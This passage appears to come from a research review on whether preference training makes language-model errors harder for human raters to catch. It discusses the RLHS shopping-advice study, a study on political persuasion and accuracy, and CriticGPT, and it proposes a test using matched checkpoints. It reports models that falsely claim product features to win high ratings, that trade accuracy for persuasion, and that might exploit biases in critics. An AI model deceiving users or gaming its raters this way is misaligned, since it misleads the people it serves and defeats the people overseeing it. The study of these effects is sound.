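In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), people who answered QuALITY questions under a time limit did better with a model's help than without it, but still worse than teams of people who had no time limit. Even when the assisted participants' combined answer had the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right only 88% of the time.

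Users also have some advantages over hired raters. They know their own circumstances, can run a program on their own data, and may learn later that advice was wrong. For some requests, such as a question about a historical event, they may never find out whether the answer was wrong.

### Three studies with human participants

The closest human evidence comes from McAleese and colleagues' work on AI critics and two other experiments. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate shopping advice before and after learning its consequences. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how training models to persuade affected people's opinions and the accuracy of the models' claims.

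| | RLHS | Levers of Political Persuasion | LLM Critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the training rewarded | A simulated user's preferences | Predicted change of opinion | Contractors' ratings of critiques |
| What people judged | Their satisfaction with advice | Their agreement with a political statement | Answers and critiques of answers |
| Human test of a model before and after the training | No | Yes | Only for critiques |
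| Source of the correct answer | A table of product features | A model with web search | Inserted bugs, or contractors' judgment |

### Shopping advice before and after the outcome

A user who rates advice on the spot has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself can influence that guess. A chatbot that falsely says a product has a feature may therefore get a better rating than one that admits the feature is missing. Liang and colleagues tested whether ratings would better reflect the quality of the advice if users knew the outcome before rating it.

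Two versions of Llama 3 8B were trained with DPO. The "RLHF" version learned from preferences given right after a conversation, and the "RLHS" version (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation) learned from preferences given after a simulation had shown what happened next. A larger language model supplied the preferences for both, so neither was trained on human feedback.

About 200 people recruited through Prolific each tried to buy a product with a required feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot had a table of the products' features, which the participants couldn't see. After deciding whether to buy, they rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could also return the product.

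The researchers scored each decision by its "true utility". Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 for a suitable product when the cheapest one cost $400 would score 0.8.

| | Trained on immediate preferences | Trained on preferences after outcomes |
|---|---|---|
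| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before the outcome, participants rated the two chatbots almost equally, even though one gave much worse advice. A developer who relied on these immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the more honest model.

Participants never used the first chatbot as it was before RLHF, so the study doesn't show that RLHF made it worse. The researchers tracked that change only in simulations with language models as the users, where satisfaction rose and true utility fell as training continued. Participants also couldn't check the advice before buying, while Wen's raters could search the passage or run the program. The researchers trained both versions on a single narrow task, in which every false claim could lead directly to a sale.

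### Persuasion and accuracy in political conversations

Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talk with language models instructed to change their minds about political issues. Participants stated how much they agreed with a position before and after the conversation. A model with web search then rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and its scores correlated strongly (0.84) with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

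The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, a language model wrote at least 12 possible replies and the reward model picked one. On open-weight versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 and 405 billion parameters, choosing replies this way increased persuasion by 2.32 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Supervised fine-tuning on especially persuasive conversations had no significant effect on persuasion but raised accuracy by 4.89 points.

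The difference between two releases of GPT-4o was larger. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. The later version predates the flattering update that OpenAI withdrew that April. The researchers attribute the gap to post-training because they believe the models were the same size. But OpenAI's methods are largely unknown, so the gap may have come from something other than preference training.

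False claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. The most persuasive models and instructions produced more factual claims, and those claims tended to be less accurate. Conversations in the most persuasive setups averaged 22.1 claims, about 6.6 of them inaccurate, while those in the average setup had 5.6, about 0.9 of them inaccurate. But when the researchers told the largest Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims without becoming significantly more persuasive. People may therefore have responded to the amount of apparent evidence, and the additional errors may have been a side effect.

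This study is strong evidence that optimizing for one human response can reduce accuracy, even in large models. In one respect it is further from standard RLHF than the RLHS study, because the models were told to persuade and the reward was a change of opinion. Choosing among 12 replies also leaves the model unchanged. Participants never judged whether individual claims were true, so the study has no false-positive rate. Opinion change can't substitute for one, because someone could change their mind about a policy while doubting some of the claims.

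### Raters with AI critics

McAleese and colleagues trained a GPT-4-based model called CriticGPT to point out errors in answers, mainly in code. To create training data, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described them. The contractors also compared critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used these comparisons for RLHF.

The reward model learned from contractors who knew where the bug was and could reward critiques for finding it. CriticGPT found more of the inserted bugs than ChatGPT did. On naturally occurring errors, a version without additional search was more thorough and more precise than a ChatGPT model with comparable training. RLHF can thus improve accuracy when raters have the information they need.

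Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to other contractors' in 63% of comparisons on naturally occurring errors. Contractors who had CriticGPT's help wrote more complete reviews than those who worked alone. They reported more imaginary bugs than unaided contractors, but fewer than CriticGPT did by itself.

The researchers also applied a critic to ChatGPT training answers that one contractor had rated "flawless", most of which weren't about code. When the critic reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases judged that the problem substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, second contractors rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time.

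This is direct evidence that raters working on a commercial assistant approved flawed answers. But the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, not all answers rated flawless. The 6% may come from answers that were less likely to be flawed, in which case the gap between the two figures overstates how much the critiques helped. A persuasive but mistaken critique could also have led contractors to mark down a good answer.

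The study did not compare ChatGPT's answers before and after RLHF. OpenAI also did not train an assistant on ratings made with a critic's help, which McAleese and colleagues describe as the ideal test but too expensive. They warn that critics could introduce consistent biases, which a model might learn to exploit.

### A test with matched checkpoints

Two searches of arXiv preprints found no blinded study of human false-positive rates on a frontier model before and after preference training. One may exist elsewhere, such as in developers' internal tests. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) addresses a related question across several model families, but its conclusion covers both increases in size and several kinds of later training, so it can't isolate the effect of preference training.

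A developer could isolate that effect by further training two copies of a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) from before preference training. Both would receive the same prompts, amount of training and verified rewards, but only one would also receive a reward based on people's preferences. This would work even for a model that goes through many rounds of mixed training and has no single "before" version.

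The tasks would need to have known answers that raters couldn't simply look up. Questions about long documents would work, as would programming tasks with many hidden tests and Naboulsi's questions without a correct citation. The models, the reward model and the raters would all need access to the full source material.

The raters should not have supplied training data, and none should judge two answers to the same question. The researchers could randomly assign them time limits of 3, 15 or 60 minutes, and include both experts and ordinary users. Putting all answers in the same format would help hide which model wrote each one. A separate comparison of answers of similar length would show whether length explained any difference.

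Raters would state the probability $p$ that an answer is correct, and their pay would fall in proportion to $(p-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A rater with no idea whether the answer is right would expect a penalty of 0.25 for stating 50% and 0.5 for stating 0% or 100%, so they would earn the most by admitting uncertainty. Wen's payments for the programming task discouraged raters from admitting uncertainty.

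The test would also need many wrong answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the false-positive rate from $p_1$ to $p_2$, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of wrong answers judged from each copy is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

For an increase from 40% to 50%, this gives about 385 wrong answers from each copy at each time limit. If each copy got 5% of questions wrong, the researchers would need about 7,700 questions. With harder questions that each copy got wrong 20% of the time, they would need about 1,900. Testing whether more time reduces the increase by ten points would take about twice as many questions. These figures assume independent verdicts, so they would be higher if each rater judged many answers.

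| Result for the copy trained on preferences | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Higher false-positive rate only at 3 minutes | More time lets raters catch the additional errors |
| Higher rate at every time limit | The errors are harder to detect even with careful checking |
| Higher rate, but not for answers of similar length | Longer answers account for the increase |
| Similar rate at every limit | The preference reward had little effect on these tasks |

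Only a developer could run this test on a closed production model, and comparing one pair of copies would show the effect of only one training run. Outside researchers could start with open models such as Tülu 3, which has versions available from before and after preference training. They could then repeat the training several times to measure how much the result varies between runs.
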